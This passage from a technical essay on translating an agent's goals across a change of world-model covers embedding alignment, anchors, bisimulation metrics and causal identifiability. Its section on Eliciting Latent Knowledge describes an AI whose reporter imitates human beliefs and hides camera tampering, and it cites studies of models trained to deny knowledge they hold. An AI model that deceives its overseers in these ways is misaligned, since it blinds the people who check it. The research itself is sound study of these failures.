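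On the molecules, the cutoff correctly flagged every unpaired map, but it also flagged all nine true-pair maps with an error below 0.05. The references had all failed, so there was no reason to expect a correct map to agree with them more than a wrong one would. Low agreement with the references is therefore evidence against a map only if the references are good.

### Models that make the same mistakes

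High agreement is misleading if the references share an error. Recent studies have found that language models often share errors when answering questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

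*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One can work out how much a shared error reduces the value of additional opinions. If m forecasts have errors with the same variance σ² and every two errors have correlation r, the error of their average has variance

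σ² (1 + (m − 1) r) / m.

This equals the variance for m / (1 + (m − 1) r) independent forecasts. With r = 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and 12 are equivalent to about 1.3. With r between 0.1 and 0.3, three people are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5 independent ones.

Excluding models known to be related may not make the references independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. If this is also true of models used as references for a mapping, their agreement may become less informative as they improve.

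These studies concern answers to questions, and the failed maps tested by Yin and colleagues behaved differently. On the English and Chinese sentences, agreement was at most 0.0028 for failed maps and at least 0.077 for successful single-pair maps. On the molecules, no unpaired map exceeded 0.0016. The agreement check detected these failures because different combinations of models had produced different wrong maps. It would fail if a bias shared by all the models led them to the same wrong map.

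### Scrambled maps and systematic errors

FOSCTTM only counts how many captions rank above the right one, so very different wrong maps can both have an error near 0.5. One might scatter buses among unrelated captions, while another consistently swaps categories, sending all buses to zebras and all apartments to food. The second kind is more dangerous for a translated goal, because the agent would pursue a coherent but wrong aim.

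The bus and apartment examples suggest that some near-chance maps keep similar things together but send them to the wrong place. But these few examples come from one map, and Yin and colleagues didn't tabulate which categories each map confused, so their results don't establish that the near-chance maps are systematically wrong in this way. A reversed map like the one in the hospital example could have an error well above 0.5. Yin and colleagues found one map with an error above 0.5, in the experiment that removed captions about animals, vehicles and food, and they describe it as anti-aligned.

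Cell biology provides clearer examples of consistent swaps. Biologists often have different measurements from different cells and want to know which cells are of the same type. Xu and McCord (2022), in *Diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data*, tested six methods that do this without known pairs. They divided the genes in mouse cortex activity data into two partly overlapping sets and treated these as two kinds of measurement. They created five versions of this problem, all with known cell types. All six methods merged the two datasets without a noticeable gap, but each matched some cell types incorrectly in at least one version.

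Xu and McCord argue that such errors will be widespread, because an algorithm can only check whether an alignment is mathematically optimal. But they didn't report whether the correct alignment would have scored better, worse or the same, so their examples could include ties and search failures as well as cases where the objective prefers the wrong alignment. The description of *multiVIB*, a newer method for combining cell data, still calls spurious alignment a persistent challenge.

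Zhou, Cao and Lu (2025) point out in *Securing diagonal integration of multimodal single-cell data against ambiguous mapping* that plausible but wrong alignments do more harm than failed ones, because users can recognize a failure but may base new hypotheses on a plausible result. They found such alignments in all the main methods they examined. In data on human cells turning into stem cells, one kind of measurement could align with the other in reverse.

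Their tool, SONATA, looks for ambiguity within a single dataset. It makes slightly altered copies of the data and matches the original to them with a Gromov-Wasserstein solver, ignoring the trivial match of each cell to itself. If two distant cells match each other more often than expected from their distance, SONATA marks them as interchangeable. It then groups such cells and lists the alternative alignments produced by swapping the groups.

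This finds ties and near-ties more thoroughly than comparing a few restarts, and it gives the user a list of rival mappings to examine. But it probably won't detect a mismatch between two rigid structures, because neither dataset contains interchangeable parts.

It is largely unknown whether the uniqueness diagnostics would have exposed the wrong maps in these experiments. Yin and colleagues didn't measure plan sharpness, steepness and restart agreement together on a wrong map, and neither Xu and McCord nor Schnaus and colleagues report such a test. Sharpness would not have helped with GeoWarP, because its assignment step always gives each item exactly one partner, whether the map is right or wrong. The solver could not improve on its moderate failures, which shows that it had reached a local optimum, but not how steeply the score falls around it. Yin and colleagues also don't report whether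 repeated fits of the same two models reached the same wrong map. Agreement between different models was low, so restarts might have disagreed too and given a warning.

The match between ten kinds of object is the closest real-data example of a wrong mapping that passes all three checks. An exact solver returns the best-scoring mapping every time, so its restarts agree unless there is a tie, and a one-to-one mapping is perfectly sharp. The published results don't include the third check, the gap between the best and second-best mappings. Schnaus and colleagues scored every mapping, so one could calculate this gap from the same data and check whether it is smaller when the best-scoring mapping is wrong.

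## Known pairs as tests of a mapping

A single known pair can sometimes show that the best-scoring mapping is wrong, which the two sets of distances can't do alone. Such a pair, called an anchor, consists of two items that someone knows correspond from evidence other than the distances. In the hospital example, a doctor who examines patients in new state a and finds them healthy supplies the anchor A–a.

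A user can give an anchor to the solver, which then considers only mappings that include it or gives it extra weight. Or the user can hold it out and check whether the finished mapping reproduces it. The same anchor can't serve both purposes, because a mapping forced to pair A with a will pass a test on that pair even if every other pair is wrong. An anchor also stops being a fair test if the user tries many mappings and keeps one that passes.

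### Anchors in the hospital example

Each anchor leaves two of the six mappings, written here as the partners of A, B and C.

| Anchor given to the solver | Best remaining mapping | Total | Other remaining mapping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–b | c, b, a (reversed) | 0 | a, b, c (intended) | 2 |
| A–a | a, b, c (intended) | 2 | a, c, b | 3.5 |
| C–c | a, b, c (intended) | 2 | b, a, c | 3.5 |

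B–b is a correct pair, but it doesn't rule out the reversed mapping, which also pairs B with b. The solver still returns the reversed mapping if it receives this pair as an anchor, and the reversed mapping passes if the user holds the pair out as a test. Either of the other anchors eliminates the reversed mapping.

Fixing A–a also raises the best total from 0 to 2. If symptoms and blood tests differed only by measurement errors of up to 0.1, the intended mapping would have a total of at most 0.03. So either the anchor is wrong or the learned distance doesn't measure what the old one did. A second anchor from an independent source helps to tell which. If another doctor finds that patients in state c are severely ill, both anchors conflict with the mapping whose total is 0, and the learned distance is more likely to be the problem.

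But a low total doesn't show that an anchor is correct. If a clerk recorded A–c by mistake, the solver would find the reversed mapping with a total of 0, so the false anchor would seem to fit better than the true one.

### How many anchors are enough?

If the states lie in a d-dimensional space and the intended mapping preserves every distance, d + 1 anchors determine it, provided no flat subspace of lower dimension contains them all. In a plane, one anchor allows any rotation around that point. Two anchors leave only a reflection across the line through them, and a third anchor off that line rules it out. Vectors with 768 numbers, a common size for image and text models, would need 769 anchors.

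This count assumes that the intended mapping is an isometry. By this count, three anchors should be enough for the three hospital states, which form a triangle in a plane, but no isometry satisfies the correct pairs A–a, B–b and C–c, because AB is 1 and ab is 2. A user can check for this by comparing the distances among the anchors on both sides. If any differ, the intended mapping isn't an isometry, but even if they all match, distances involving states without anchors may still differ.

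Held-out anchors can test a mapping without any assumption about geometry. Suppose a mapping is wrong on a fraction e of cases. The chance that k random held-out anchors include at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

For e = 1%, the chance of catching a bad mapping reaches 95% at k = 299. If 299 anchors all pass, the user can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Testing several mappings on the same set requires more anchors, since each bad mapping has its own chance of passing. With 20 candidates, 597 anchors are enough to ensure a less than 5% chance that any mapping with an error rate of 1% or more passes.

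### Rare states and where to place anchors

The formula treats all errors alike, but a goal may depend mostly on a few rare states. If a mapping's only error is to give a deadly drug reaction the utility of good health, and that reaction occurs in one case in 10,000, then 299 random anchors have only a 3% chance of including it. A 95% chance would require 29,956 anchors.

The error rate can also change once the agent starts acting. Because the agent seeks out states that the mapping overvalues, a reaction that was rare when people collected the anchors could become common.

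A better use of a limited number of anchors is to place them where plausible mappings disagree about utility. Let φ₁, …, φₘ be the candidates, for example every mapping whose residual is below some limit. For each new state x, compute the spread

Δ(x) = max U(φᵣ(x)) − min U(φᵣ(x)),

where the maximum and minimum run over the candidates. Then find the true partner of a state with a large spread. In the hospital example, three mappings have a total of at most 2, and they assign these utilities:

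| New state | Intended (a, b, c) | Reversed (c, b, a) | Runner-up (b, c, a) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | −10 | −10 | 20 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| c | −10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

States a and c have the same spread, but c is the better choice because each candidate mapping gives it a different partner. Learning c's partner therefore leaves only one mapping, while learning that a belongs with C would leave two.

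This method can't find an error that all the candidates share, since the spread there is zero. So some random anchors are still useful, as are anchors for the states that the translated goal ranks highest. It may also be impossible to determine the true partner of the state with the largest spread.

### What a few pairs achieve in practice

In experiments with real models, a few anchors can be remarkably effective, provided the geometry is already informative. GeoWarP uses them in both of its steps. When it matches clusters, it looks for the matching π that maximizes

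Σ K(i, j) L(π(i), π(j)) + 2 Σ K(i, a) L(π(i), a).

K and L are the centered similarities within the two models. The first sum compares clusters with each other, and the second compares each cluster i with each anchor a. Two clusters are therefore more likely to match if they have similar relations to the anchors. When GeoWarP updates the rotation, it gives the anchors the same total weight as all the inferred matches in the batch. With ten anchors and a batch of 10,000, each anchor counts as much as 1,000 inferred matches, and one wrong anchor would carry 5% of the total weight.

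Yin and colleagues compared GeoWarP with a rotation fitted to the known pairs alone. The next table gives the average FOSCTTM error over three seeds for an easy and a hard combination of models. The easy one is a DINOv2 model with Qwen3 text vectors, which GeoWarP can align without any pairs. The hard one is iBOT-B with MPNet, where GeoWarP's error without pairs is 0.454.

| Known pairs | Easy: GeoWarP | Easy: rotation alone | Hard: GeoWarP | Hard: rotation alone |
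|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0151 | 0.429 | 0.404 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.133 | 0.179 | 0.288 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.0160 | 0.0446 | 0.0661 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 | 0.0227 | 0.0193 |

With ten anchors, about 260 wrong captions out of some 40,500 rank above the right one for the average photograph on the easy combination, compared with about 7,250 on the hard one. With 1,000 anchors, about 920 still rank above it on the hard combination.

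With 1,000 pairs on the hard combination, GeoWarP does slightly worse than the plain rotation, probably because half the weight in each update still goes to inferred matches, and for iBOT-B the objective tends to favor wrong ones. Better geometry helped more here than extra anchors. Yin and colleagues combined models to obtain a map that reached 0.0198 without any image-caption pairs and 0.0147 with ten.

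Very few known pairs may also fail to help. For a DINOv3 model and MPNet, GeoWarP's average error was 0.138 without pairs, 0.192 with one pair and 0.0265 with ten. The increase with one pair could be due to chance, since there were only three seeds, or the pair could have distorted the fit because it counts as much as 10,000 inferred matches.

A user with only ten pairs has to divide them between fitting and testing, but even three held-out pairs can expose a useless map. A map that ranks the true partners at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of placing all three in the top 10% of candidates. But three pairs give almost no evidence about whether a generally good map makes errors on 1% of cases.

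### Seeded matching and relative representations

GeoWarP's cluster matching resembles seeded graph matching, which uses some known pairs, called seeds, to match other members of two networks. If someone in one network knows the people from that network in seeds 1, 4 and 7, a good candidate for their match is someone in the other network who knows those people's partners. The method also uses connections among people who aren't in the seeds, so each new match can help identify others.

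Relative representations, which Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, use only the relations to anchors. They replace an item's vector x with a list of its similarities to k anchors,

r(x) = (s(x, a₁), …, s(x, aₖ)).

Rotating the whole space changes none of these similarities. If two models differ only by a rotation, an item gets the same list of similarities in both, so there is no need to fit a map. Schnaus and colleagues explain that a method called ASIF uses such lists to connect images and text. ASIF ignores the relations among unanchored items, so one would expect it to need more anchors. On the easy combination, Yin and colleagues measured an error of 0.203 for ASIF with ten pairs and 0.0151 with 1,000. GeoWarP achieved about the same error with one pair as ASIF did with 1,000.

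Both methods rely on the two geometries agreeing. In the hospital example, with B–b as the only anchor, A is 1 away from B and C is 2 away, while a is 2 away from b and c is 1 away. Matching states by these distances pairs A with c and C with a, so a correct anchor again leads to the reversed mapping. If the geometry is misleading, these methods can map every state except the anchor wrongly.

### Finding anchors after an ontology shift

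An agent that still has its old model can produce anchors by giving the same observation to both models and recording the old and new states they assign. The shared observation links the two states regardless of their distances, as the color codes do in the study by Kawakita and colleagues. Actions available in both ontologies can also provide links.

However, these anchors are only as accurate as the old model's descriptions. If the agent replaced the old model because it described certain situations incorrectly, anchors from those situations will contain the same mistakes. Excluding them leaves only anchors from situations that the old model described well, so the anchors are no longer a random sample of the states the agent will face. Labeling states by hand has the same problem, because people can label only the situations they understand.

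*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines a severe form of this problem, using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good, but some of these plans involve tampering with the camera while a thief removes the diamond. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering, so the developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor represents.

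Christiano and colleagues model the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for where the diamond is. The predictor's might instead have one for what occupies each point in space. They contrast two possible reporters:

- The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It plays the part of a correct φ.
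- The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Situation | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a faked image | No | No | Yes |

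The reporters agree on every case that people can label correctly, so no number of such anchors can distinguish them, whether the developers use them for training or hold them out. In the formula for random anchors, the human simulator's e is 0 on these cases, however often it is wrong about hidden thefts. These anchors are like B–b, which the intended and reversed mappings share. If people mislabel some cases, the anchors even favor the human simulator, because it reproduces people's mistakes.

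*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A goal such as keeping a diamond safe would depend on that mapping.

### Proposed solutions

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a conceivable case where it fails. One proposal is to get better labels from people who plan a theft, since they know what happened and can correctly label footage that would fool an observer. Such labels rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent. The direct translator and this improved simulator would differ only on tricks that no person would think of.

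AI assistants could help people understand more, but they might not keep up with what the predictor learns. People could also adopt the model of the world that predicts best. In the worst case, that model would no longer contain a variable for the diamond, and people would have to solve the ontology shift themselves.

Another approach is to train the reporter with a penalty that favors the direct translator over the human simulator when both fit the labels. A penalty on complexity might work, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, but translating a large enough predictor could be more complex still. A penalty on computation time seemed more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues found a possible counterexample to this penalty too, but couldn't rule out training data that would make it work.

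The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and gives a counterexample to each. One type was to train many reporters and select those that agree with the rest. This helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and if training favors human simulators, agreement will tend to favor them too.

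A proposal closer to value translation was to train a series of gradually stronger predictors and update the reporter a little each time. A reporter that was truthful for a simple predictor might then stay truthful, because small updates would be easier than switching to human simulation. The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, entirely different way of making predictions. The reporter would then need a new translator, and adding a human simulator might be easier than learning one. Likewise, an agent that changes its ontology gradually could keep a good mapping until it makes a large change.

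These counterexamples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail with real systems. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem doesn't rule out that such training usually works, and it doesn't cover methods that examine an agent's internal workings.

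### What later experiments found

Some experiments that look inside models are encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models trained to give wrong answers under certain conditions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple linear probes on the models' internal activity could recover correct answers even when the output was wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Many of their techniques beat simple baselines at helping another model guess the fact. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model complete it.

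Correct anchors from easy cases may not carry over to hard ones if the model represents some other feature more strongly than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that learn to recognize truth from easy labelled cases or without labels. In one test, a language model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a math problem, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Performance fell when features like this were prominent enough. In another test, most methods asked to judge whether political statements were factually correct picked up the statements' political leaning instead. Combining easy labels with unlabelled data helped only partly, and no technique was reliable.

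In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge answers to one-digit additions, using simulated evaluators that also rewarded it for accepting wrong answers. Each prompt told the model how reliable its feedback was by stating how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the team then asked for judgments suited to a stricter evaluator than any in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training.

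The Alignment Research Center had considered labelling evaluators in this way and warned that a model might behave badly for a level of quality it had never seen. Three of the nine training runs did fail to improve. Harris and colleagues could identify them because they knew the sums, but people who need to elicit such knowledge don't already have it.

Some facts that people can't check at first become checkable later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The owner could open the vault after a prediction and look for the diamond. The cases that people had misjudged would make the best held-out anchors, because a reporter that only simulates those people would fail on them. The owner would still have to choose which predictions to check, and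 the inspection could miss a theft that left a convincing fake.

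## Interventions and shared actions as tests

Opening the vault tests a prediction by acting on the world. An agent can test a mapping similarly, by taking an action that exists in both ontologies and comparing the effects. De Blanc builds this comparison into the search for the mapping.

### De Blanc's procedure

Each ontology in the procedure is a finite set of hidden states. At every step the agent takes an action, the model moves to its next state with some probability, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, T₀ˣ is the table of transition probabilities between states in the old ontology, and T₁ˣ is the table for the new ontology. A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state of the old and new ontologies, respectively.

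De Blanc looks for two probabilistic mappings, φ from new states to old ones and ψ (psi) from old to new, that let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of x in the new model, one translates the new state into old states with φ, applies x in the old model, and translates the result back with ψ. The combined table ψT₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The procedure minimizes

Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

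where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up over the states.

In the corridor example, the agent can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Translating an old inner cell into the new model and back returns about 85% of its probability to the same cell. Translating the new middle cell into the old model and back returns only 28%, because the old model has no separate state for it.

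The reversed corridor mapping ties with the intended one on distances alone, but it fails this test. Suppose φ takes the new right end to the old left end. In the new model, moving right from the right end leaves the agent in place. In the old model, moving right from the left end takes the agent to the next cell. The reversed mapping therefore assigns probability 0 to something that always happens, which makes the divergence infinite. The same would happen even if the two ends looked the same to the agent.

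The test works because "right" is the same action in both models. De Blanc assumes that actions and sensor readings are fixed features of the agent's body and leaves open what to do when someone replaces its sensors or motors.

One objection to the procedure is that an agent rarely has to construct φ from nothing, because the evidence for a new ontology usually also suggests a mapping. Special relativity, for example, limited velocities to the speed of light and gave a rule for combining them. Such evidence would be a valuable check on φ. Developers are less likely to have it if they just train a new model that predicts better, since nobody then derives the new states from the old ones.

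Even a correct φ may not produce the utility the designers wanted. Suppose the old model divides a line into ten positions and the new one into 100, and the agent wants to get as close as possible to one end. If φ maps ten new positions to each old one, the translated utility rises in steps, and the agent is indifferent among the ten positions nearest that end. A probabilistic φ could smooth out the steps. But whether the utility should be smooth depends on what the designers wanted, which no test of φ can determine. The choice of Kullback-Leibler divergence also lacks a clear justification, and another measure could rank imperfect mappings differently.

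### Actions in the hospital example

Suppose the hospital has a drug that moves patients one step toward good health. In the old model, it takes C to B and B to A, and leaves healthy patients in A. Doctors give it to a patient in new state b, and the next blood test shows state a. Each mapping predicts what should have happened:

| Partners of A, B, C | Old partner of b | Predicted state after the drug | Agrees with the result? |
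|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (intended) | B | a | Yes |
| c, b, a (reversed) | B | c | No |
| b, c, a | A | b | No |
| a, c, b | C | c | No |
| b, a, c | A | b | No |
| c, a, b | C | a | Yes |

One patient rules out four mappings, including the reversed one, which has a perfect residual. A second patient, who moves from c to b, rules out (c, a, b), which predicts that patients in c stay there when given the drug.

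Real drugs are less reliable, so the test needs more patients. Suppose a mildly ill patient recovers with probability 0.7, becomes severely ill with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays the same. The reversed mapping swaps the first two probabilities. Each recovery is then seven times as likely under the intended mapping as under the reversed one, and each deterioration is one-seventh as likely. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows by (0.7 − 0.1) · ln 7 ≈ 1.17 per patient on average, so after six patients the ratio is typically about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the intended mapping. Testing more patients therefore corrects the agent's error, unlike measuring distances more precisely, which only made it more confident in the wrong mapping.

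Taking a patient's temperature provides no evidence about which mapping is correct, because it leaves each patient's state unchanged, as all six mappings predict. An action known only to keep patients in B, and observed to keep them in b, can't distinguish the intended mapping from the reversed one, because both pair B with b.

The drug also loses its value as a test if the agent doesn't know which action it is. Suppose the old model has two actions: giving the drug and withholding treatment, which takes A to B and B to C and leaves C in place. The new model has two unlabeled actions:

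- x takes c to b and b to a, and leaves a in place. This is the drug.
- y takes a to b and b to c, and leaves c in place. This is withholding treatment.

If the agent also matches actions by their structure, it can keep the reversed mapping by pairing x with withholding treatment and y with the drug. Under the reversed mapping, x takes A to B, takes B to C, and leaves C in place, as withholding treatment does. The transitions now fit both mappings perfectly, so the agent chooses by the distances, which favor the reversed mapping because its total is 0 rather than 2. An agent that maximizes the translated utility would then withhold treatment while classifying this as giving the drug.

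To rule out a wrong mapping that passes a uniqueness check, someone has to know either an action's identity or its outcome in both ontologies. A doctor who sees that action x makes patients better can reject a mapping that pairs x with withholding treatment, even without knowing what x is.

The tie would also disappear if the two actions had different structures. For example, if the drug cured severe illness in one step while untreated patients still got worse one step at a time, no pairing of the actions would fit the reversed mapping. But this is another argument from uniqueness, and it identifies the intended mapping only if the actions have the same effects in both models.

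### Bisimulation metrics and the value of a state

In 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup introduced bisimulation metrics to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to maximize a reward. These metrics treat two states as close if they give similar rewards and the same actions lead from them to similar states. If the reward r depends only on the state, one version is

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ · maxₓ W(Pₓ(s), Pₓ(t)).

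Here γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and Pₓ(s) is the distribution of next states after action x. Turning one distribution into another means moving weight between states, and W is the smallest possible total of weight moved times the distance d it moves. Since d appears on both sides, we start with d = 0 everywhere and apply the formula repeatedly until d settles.

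Let V(s) be the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s. Then

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With no steps left, both values are 0. Suppose the bound holds for k steps. With one more step, the immediate rewards differ by |r(s) − r(t)|. For any action, the expected later values differ by at most W, because moving weight between two states changes the average value by at most the weight moved times the distance between the states. Discounting this later difference and adding the reward difference gives at most d(s, t).

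Someone comparing two ontologies can put all their states into one collection and apply the same formula. But the bound assumes that the states of both models already have rewards on the same scale and that the actions have matching names. In value translation, a new state has no reward until φ assigns one. If r(x) = U(φ(x)), every new state has the same reward as its partner, whatever φ is, so the reward term can't detect a wrong partner.

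In the hospital example, if the agent matches actions by structure, the reversed mapping puts every state at distance 0 from its partner. The bound then guarantees that each state and its partner have the same value, but those values are computed with the reversed rewards.

The metric becomes useful when the action names are known. State a has a reward of −10 under the reversed mapping, while state A has a reward of 10, and patients in either state stay there when given the drug. With γ = 0.9, d(a, A) = 20 + 0.9 · d(a, A), so d(a, A) = 200. The drug leads from b to a and from B to A, so d(b, B) = 0.9 · 200 = 180. The reversed mapping pairs b with B, so this large distance shows that the mapping is wrong.

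Comparing the values of b and B would not have revealed the mapping error, because both are 90. The agent earns 90 from B by giving the drug and from b by withholding treatment. Equal values are therefore weak evidence that an agent will pursue its old goal.

### Imitation by an agent with a different body

Fickinger and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert from distances alone, with no shared action names. Each agent learned from a single demonstration.

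The theorem assumes that two distance-preserving maps, one of states and one of actions, turn the expert's task into the agent's. The maps must also preserve rewards, next-state probabilities and the distribution of starting states, but nobody needs to know what the maps are. The expert's optimal behavior then has an exact copy in the agent's task, so the minimum residual is zero. Any behavior that reaches zero must be isometric to that copy.

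The conditions on rewards and transitions guarantee that a good behavior is among those with the lowest residual. The objective does not depend on rewards, transitions, or even the order in which the agent visits the states.

In the first of three experiments, the agent's maze was a mirror image of the expert's. Every behavior isometric to an optimal one was itself optimal, so the ambiguity did no harm, and the agent learned to reach the goal. In the second, an agent used a demonstration with a simple pendulum to learn to swing up a pole on a cart. The two tasks had different numbers of dimensions, so the method can succeed outside the theorem's conditions.

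In the third experiment, a simulated two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. Depending on the random seed, it learned to run either forward or backward. Running backward fits the demonstration's distances but fails the task, much as the reversed mapping does in the hospital example. Across five seeds, the imitation reward rose quickly and consistently in all three experiments, so a user could not have told from the learning curves which direction the walker had learned.

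The task's own reward can provide the missing information. In two more tests, Fickinger and colleagues combined imitation with a reward that the agent received only for reaching the end of a maze or keeping the pole up for ten consecutive steps. A standard learner learned nothing useful from this reward alone. In the maze, the combination did about as well as a learner that had the same reward and a demonstration from an agent with the same body as the learner. They didn't test the combination on the walker. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* mentions another option, keypoint-guided transport, for users who already know some pairs of corresponding states.

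### What causal representation learning can identify

So far, each model has come with a list of states. An agent that learns from images or blood tests also has to discover the variables behind its data. Causal representation learning studies when this is possible. In its models, hidden variables Z influence one another and produce the observations X through an unknown mixing function. The researcher sees how X changes when someone intervenes on Z, usually without knowing which variable the intervention changed.

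The results depend on the kind of intervention. A do-intervention fixes a variable at a constant value. A perfect intervention removes the influence of the variable's causes but still lets it vary at random. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes without necessarily removing that dependence.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, show what can go wrong when one variable has no intervention. In one model, Z₂ influences Z₁, while in the other the two are independent:

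- Model 1: Z₁ = −Z₂ + noise, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂
- Model 2: Z₁ = noise, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂

When Z₂ and the noise both have variance 1, the two models give X₁ a variance of 20 and X₂ a variance of 13, with a covariance of −16. Reducing the variance of Z₂ to 0.25 changes these values to 8, 6.25 and −7 in both models. No amount of such data can show whether Z₂ influences Z₁.

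A perfect intervention on Z₁ would distinguish the two models. If it removes the influence of Z₂ in model 1 and keeps the noise, the variance of X₁ falls to 8. In model 2, that variance is 16 plus four times the variance of Z₁, so no perfect intervention on Z₁ can bring it below 16.

Squires and colleagues prove that when all the relations are linear, one perfect intervention on each hidden variable, together with data from the undisturbed system, is enough. In the worst case it is also necessary. Suitable soft interventions reveal which variables are upstream of which, but not which influences are direct.

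Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, allow the mixing function to be a polynomial and make no assumption about how the hidden variables depend on each other. They train an encoder to recover the variables and require one of its outputs to stay constant on data where someone has fixed a variable zᵢ. Because the mixing is polynomial, each output must be a weighted sum of the hidden variables plus a constant. If the other variables are still free to vary in every direction, the output can stay constant only if their weights are zero. This leaves

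ẑ = e·zᵢ + b,

where e and b are unknown numbers.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, assume no particular formula for either the causal relations or the mixing. They do assume that the number of variables is known, that the mixing is smooth and invertible, and that influences along different paths never cancel exactly. The next table compares the three sets of results. All of them also need data without interventions, except the one in the last row.

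| Result | Form of the model | Interventions needed | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear relations and mixing | One perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial mixing | One do-intervention per variable | Order, shift and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Any smooth, invertible mixing; no fine-tuned coincidences | One perfect intervention per variable | Order, where the causal graph allows it, and any smooth, invertible rescaling |
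| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Any smooth, invertible mixing | Two different perfect interventions per variable | The same |

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes the usual ambiguity as Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*_π(j)). Each learned variable Zⱼ corresponds to exactly one true variable, but π can reorder the variables and ψⱼ can rescale each one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data can't remove this ambiguity in their setting.

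This ambiguity can reverse a goal. Suppose one hidden variable is the severity of an illness. Because e can be negative, the learned variable may rise as severity falls. A goal of keeping the learned variable low would then make patients as ill as possible, even though the encoder satisfies the theorem exactly. Squires and colleagues call the labeling of the hidden variables unimportant, which is reasonable for recovering a causal graph, but a goal depends on which variable is which and which direction is better.

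Newer results mostly reduce the number of interventions needed or relax the conditions on them. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, show that logarithmically many interventions can be enough if each one affects several variables, and give finite-sample guarantees. The lower bound of one intervention per variable still holds, since it applies to interventions on single variables. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews extensions to soft interventions and to unknown interventions on several variables at once. According to *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026), some interventions recover each variable only up to a mixture with its direct causes.

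Knowing that two interventions act on the same variable doesn't reveal which variable it is. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that, for single-variable interventions, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a reordering. For example, if the hospital knows that two drugs act on the same variable, it can group their effects but can't tell whether that variable is severity or blood pressure.

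An action that can be identified in both ontologies can help show which variables correspond. If a drug is known to reduce severity in the old model, and it directly changes only one variable in the new model, the hospital can pair that variable with severity. The direction of the change then determines which end of the new scale is healthy. An unknown rescaling can still distort the size of differences, which matters if the agent has to weigh a small improvement for many patients against a large one for a few.

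### When the mapping defines the intervention

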